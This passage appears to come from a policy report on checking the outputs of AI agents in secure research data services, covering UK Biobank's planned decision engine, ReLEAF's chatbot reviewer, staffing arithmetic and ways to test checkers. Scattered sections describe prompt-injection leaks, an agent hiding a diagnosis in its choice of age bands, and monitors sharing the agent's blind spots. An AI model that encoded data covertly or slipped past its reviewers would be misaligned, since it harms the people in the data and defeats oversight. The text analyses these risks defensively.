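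The log contained the full address, including the reference number, so a user who checked could find out what had happened. An investigating agent then traced the cause to the web page without showing the secret to the provider, but the number had already reached the attacker. The stated reason for the disclosure was "execute the model-selected external tool", which would fit almost any request and so would not help a user find the suspicious one.

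A log would be even less useful against a hidden message. If an agent encoded a diagnosis in its choice of age bands, the log entry would show an accurate table sent to an approved recipient. CORDE also does not cover signals in the timing of requests or what recipients do with the data.

If an agent leaks data through a restaurant search, finding the leak in the log the next day may be good enough. But an operator should block an email containing a diagnosis until a rule or a person has allowed it, because logging the email can't undo the disclosure.

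## Whether checking can keep pace with agents

A service can have a person approve every release only if it has enough staff to do it. Many services found this hard before agents arrived. DARE UK described manual output checking as a bottleneck in 2023, when nearly all outputs came from human researchers.

### How many checkers agents would need

In the committee report on the Xianyu listings, UK Biobank (2026) estimated that a manual airlock would need more than 80 full-time staff. The report does not explain the figure. If each check takes 30 minutes and each checker works seven hours a day, 80 people could check about 1,120 outputs a day. UK Biobank had 28,582 researchers to notify when it closed the platform, so at that rate each could submit about one output every five weeks.

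Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026), in *ReLEAF*, timed an expert who reviewed researchers' requests to run code on confidential school data. Most reviews took thirty minutes or less, so thirty minutes is a plausible figure for one review.

Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 agents that each produce five outputs a day. Checking 5,000 outputs at 30 minutes each takes 2,500 hours, so the organisation would need about 357 checkers working seven-hour days. If two people checked each output independently, as at ONS, it would need about 714. Even if each check took ten minutes and each output had only one checker, it would need about 119.

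With 300 checkers instead of the 357 needed, the backlog would grow by 800 outputs a day and reach 16,000 after 20 working days. Human researchers might submit less when they see a long queue, but agents would keep submitting unless someone limited them. As the backlog grew, managers would be under pressure to approve files without reading them properly.

Current volumes can be far lower. In an hour, the 1,000 agents would submit more outputs than the number of requests the Czech synthetic-data service received in almost 15 months.

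### Ways to reduce the work

The table shows how many checkers the same 1,000 agents would need under different remedies. The assumptions are illustrative, and an operator could combine several remedies.

| Remedy | Assumption | Checkers needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | A person checks everything | 357 |
| Fewer outputs | Each agent submits one a day | 71 |
| Automatic rules | Rules decide 90% of cases | 36 |
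| Software that assists a person | Each check takes half as long | 179 |
| Sampling with later audit | People check 5% after release | 18 |
| AI reviewer | It refers 2% to a person | 7 |

Submitting less is the simplest remedy. An agent may try 20 versions of a table, but usually only the last one has to leave the environment. Smaller outputs also help, since packing five results into one file barely reduces the checker's work. Ito and colleagues tried limiting each request to the information needed to answer the research question. Several participants doubted that reviewers could apply this limit consistently, and the researchers later softened the wording.

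Automatic limits like DataSHIELD's work well for ordinary tables. The 90% in the table comes from Ritchie's estimate of the share of requests that are routine. The other 10% are the difficult ones, and if each took an hour, the organisation would need 71 checkers instead of 36. Software such as SACRO makes each check easier, but a person still has to open every file.

Sampling takes few staff because most outputs leave unchecked. If people audit 5% of outputs, a single disclosive one has a 95% chance of being missed. An agent that leaks repeatedly is easier to catch, but it would take 59 leaks for the chance of finding at least one to reach 95%, and by then the information would already be outside. Sampling is therefore reasonable for monitoring low-risk outputs but does little to protect sensitive information such as a diagnosis.

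### UK Biobank's planned decision engine

UK Biobank wants software to make most of these decisions. UK Biobank (2025) announced that output checks would help it gain certification from the Department of Health and the NHS to keep offering linked health records and to add family doctors' records. In its tender *"Airlock" Output Checking System* (2026), published on 12 February, the charity sought a partner to build a "decision engine" for about £2 million, enough to pay 80 people £25,000 each for one year.

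The engine has two parts. The "Data Trust Engine" searches a file for sensitive information, using rules and adjustable thresholds, and scores how much the file could disclose. The "Researcher Behaviour Engine" scores the researcher's credibility using UK Biobank's access system and research platform. The file then gets a green rating if it passes, red if it fails, or amber if the result is unclear.

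The amount of work this saves depends mainly on the amber files, which a person may need to check. If one file in ten were amber and those files took as long to check as the average file, UK Biobank would need about eight checkers instead of 80.

The tender is ambiguous about whether the researcher's score helps determine a file's colour or only affects how people review amber files. Under the first reading, a good reputation might turn a doubtful file green without anyone looking at it. The people who reportedly exported data through colleagues' accounts would then have benefited from those colleagues' reputations.

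Reputation is an even weaker guide for agents than for researchers. An agent could earn an excellent score from thousands of harmless tables and then follow a planted instruction in the next file it reads. An operator could use a bad record as a reason for extra checks, but should not let a good record replace checking. These points about agents are inferences, because UK Biobank designed the score for researchers.

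UK Biobank argues in the tender that manual checks are expensive, cannot cope with its number of users and "do not provide a failsafe". Its researchers had produced more than 20,000 publications, 5,000 of them in the previous year. That scale makes a strong case for automation, but the engine is still unproven. Until it is ready, researchers will depend on the limited manual check that Collins announced.

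### What happened when an AI reviewed requests

Ito and colleagues at Kyoto University tested AI review in a system called ReLEAF, which holds data on Japanese schoolchildren, such as test scores and time spent on an e-book system. Researchers first explore synthetic records and can then submit Python code to run on the real ones. A person must approve the request before the researcher can download the result.

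In the first trial, four graduate students had to put each request through three language models before sending it to the human reviewer. They made 38 requests and withdrew eight after seeing the AI reviews. Some students found the reviews hard to understand and just followed the majority of the three models. Ito and colleagues worried that the students were relying on the AI instead of learning the rules, so they replaced the compulsory review with an optional chatbot that could explain its decisions.

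Six researchers used the new version and sent 40 requests, about half of them without consulting the chatbot. Several said the chatbot was useful for a final check. One was trying to find the five weeks in which study habits best distinguished groups of pupils. The chatbot flagged the groups as too small, and still did so after several changes. The researcher sent the request anyway, and the human expert approved it. The researcher described the chatbot as not very accurate and sometimes too confident.

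In the last trial, with 90 undergraduates, Ito and colleagues let the chatbot answer "unsure". This time it missed a real problem in a request from a student who had grouped 120 pupils by the share of weeks in which they used the e-books. The student's table hid the test scores of the least active group but still showed that the group contained only one pupil. The chatbot had helped the student develop the request and then approved it, but the human expert rejected it.

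A minimum-count rule would have caught that table without any AI. Ito and colleagues had left such rules out to keep the prototype simple, so the mistake partly supports running simple rules before an AI reviewer.

The trials show more about users than about the staff who protect the data. Ito and colleagues did not interview data custodians, and one author did all the human reviewing. This reviewer handled most of the undergraduates' requests within ten minutes, partly by not reading the code closely when the output seemed clear. That shortcut would miss a table with false labels, which an agent could produce by mistake or on purpose. Code length also predicted review time poorly, so an operator could not easily use it to plan staffing.

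### Rare leaks and false alarms

Most outputs are probably harmless, and this makes even a good checker's alarms hard to use. Suppose 10 of 10,000 outputs are disclosive. An AI reviewer catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosive | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 199.8 | 9,790.2 | 9,990 |
| Total | 209.3 | 9,790.7 | 10,000 |

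The reviewer raises about 209 alarms, of which 9 or 10 are real, or roughly 21 false alarms for each real one. After a few days, the person investigating them may start approving flagged files out of habit, and the second check would then lose much of its value.

Fewer false alarms would help a great deal. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless outputs instead of 2%, it would raise about 29 alarms, and almost a third would be real. An operator could reduce false alarms by giving agents fixed table formats, so that fewer harmless outputs look strange.

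The passed column also matters. The 1,000 agents would produce 10,000 outputs every two days, so the reviewer would miss a disclosive output about once every four days, or about 60 times over 250 working days. Whether this is acceptable depends on what leaks. Leaking a count of three in a table about e-books is much less serious than leaking a file of patients' diagnoses.

### Expert judgement and tired people

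One argument against AI-only checking is that some decisions need an expert. A checker may have to know that a zero is expected, that local people would recognise an unusual patient, or that a detail is important enough to justify a small risk. Ito and colleagues found their chatbot unreliable at judging disclosure. They conclude that AI should help researchers understand the rules and that people should remain responsible for the decision.

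Human checkers miss problems too. Someone who checks 14 files a day will probably skim a few, and most candidates in the output-checking exam overlooked the saturated regression. Researchers can't be relied on to catch problems either. Before the second ReLEAF trial, 17 of them did exercises in spotting problem outputs and got only 47% right. Nobody checked the work of ReLEAF's human expert, so the study cannot show whether the expert missed fewer problems than the chatbot would have.

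The reply is a good argument against treating a person's approval as proof of safety, but a weaker one for removing people altogether. A tired checker's mistakes affect the files that person checks, whereas an AI reviewer may make the same mistake on every similar file in the organisation.

I think software should be able to reject any output but approve only the simplest ones by itself. A table in a fixed format that passes every rule could leave the environment without a person seeing it, provided the software also compares it with earlier releases. Someone should read a written summary of patients' letters before it leaves. If there are too few people to read the summaries, the operator should have the agents write fewer.

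### A reviewer with the agent's blind spots

Using the same model for the agent and its reviewer is convenient but risky. *Verify and Protect Before You Trust* (Tam, 2026) describes this risk for national statistical offices that use AI to write and test statistical programs. If one tool writes both the program and its test, the same error can appear in both, and the program will pass despite the error. Extending this point from program testing to the checking of an agent's outputs is an inference.

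If a model wrongly classifies every table as safe once dashes replace a pupil's scores, it will submit tables like the one in ReLEAF when acting as an agent and probably approve them when acting as a reviewer. That may be what happened with ReLEAF's chatbot, though one case cannot establish the cause.

An agent's own checking makes this worse. If an agent drafts 1,000 tables that would each disclose something, and it recognises and fixes the problem in 950, it submits the other 50. A reviewer that catches 95% of problems, and whose errors are unrelated to the agent's, would stop 47 or 48 of these. A reviewer built on the agent's model might stop very few, even if it caught 95% of ordinary mistakes in a test, because the 50 are the cases that the model failed to recognise.

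Tam describes three levels of independence. A new session of the same model can catch slips that the earlier session did not recheck, but it shares that session's training and systematic errors. A model from another developer avoids the blind spots specific to the first model, but it still relies on AI reasoning. The strongest check comes from outside AI, such as a person who did not work on the program, a separately written benchmark or data with a known answer. Tam requires at least a different model for the auditor.

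A simple program that counts the people behind each cell would be an outside check of this kind on an agent's outputs, and it would not repeat the model's mistakes about dashes. A model from a second developer would be useful for checking prose, where simple rules are little help. But two models can disagree, as the AI judges in the Redpanda study often did about disclosures, and then a person has to decide.

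Shared errors also weaken the Five Safes as a whole. Tam cites a formula in which the controls multiply one another's protection. With two controls, it becomes

Pr(*D* | *S*₁ and *S*₂) = Pr(*D* | *S*₁) × Pr(*D* | *S*₂) / Pr(*D*)

Here *D* is a disclosure, and *S*₁ and *S*₂ mean that each control is in place. If 10% of outputs would be disclosive without either control and each control alone reduces this to 1%, both together reduce it to 0.1%. The formula assumes that the controls work independently. If one model is both the vetted agent (safe people) and the checker (safe outputs), the two controls may fail on the same files, and the true figure could stay close to 1%.

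A reviewer also has to read whatever the agent submits. If a planted instruction has misled the agent, its report may repeat the instruction and mislead the reviewer too. The operator can lower this risk by using a different model for the reviewer and by showing the reviewer only the numbers when it does not need the text.

### Testing the checkers

An operator should test any checker, human or AI, before trusting its approvals. Overall accuracy is nearly useless for this. The AI reviewer in the example above is right on 98% of outputs, but a program that approved everything would be right on 99.9%. The operator needs to know both the share of disclosive outputs that the checker catches and the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags.

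Real leaks are too rare to give the first figure quickly. At one in 1,000, the operator would have to examine 100,000 outputs to find 100 disclosive ones. Planting test cases is much faster. Tam recommends testing statistical methods on simulated data where the right answer is known, and an operator could test output checkers in a similar way:

1. Specialists write 100 disclosive outputs about invented patients. They include small counts, hidden cells that a reader can recover from totals, pairs of tables that differ by one person, and records buried in a notebook.
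2. A program mixes them into the ordinary queue, where the checkers cannot tell them apart.
3. The program records each decision and removes the test cases before anything leaves.
4. The operator calculates the catch rate for each type of problem.

If a checker catches 95 of the 100, its true catch rate on such cases is probably between 89% and 98%. Even if it catches all 100, it could still miss up to about 3% of such cases. The results for each type are less certain because each has fewer cases, but they are often more useful, since a checker could catch every small count, miss every buried record and still have a high average.

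People and other models should write some of the cases, because the agent's own model would tend to leave out problems it cannot detect. The operator should also add new cases after every real leak. To test for tiredness, the operator could plant similar cases in the morning and late in the afternoon. UK Biobank could submit some from accounts with excellent reputations to find out whether its decision engine is more lenient with them.

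Planted cases cover only the problems that someone thought of. Two checkers working separately on the same real outputs can help estimate how many disclosive outputs they both miss. Suppose a person finds eight and an AI finds six, with four in common. The person found four of the AI's six, or two-thirds. If the person also found two-thirds of all the disclosive outputs, there are about 12 in total. Together they found 10, which leaves about two that neither found.

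With such small numbers this is only a rough estimate, and it depends on the checkers making independent mistakes. Two copies of one model might both find the same eight outputs. The calculation would then put the total at eight, however many leaks both had missed.
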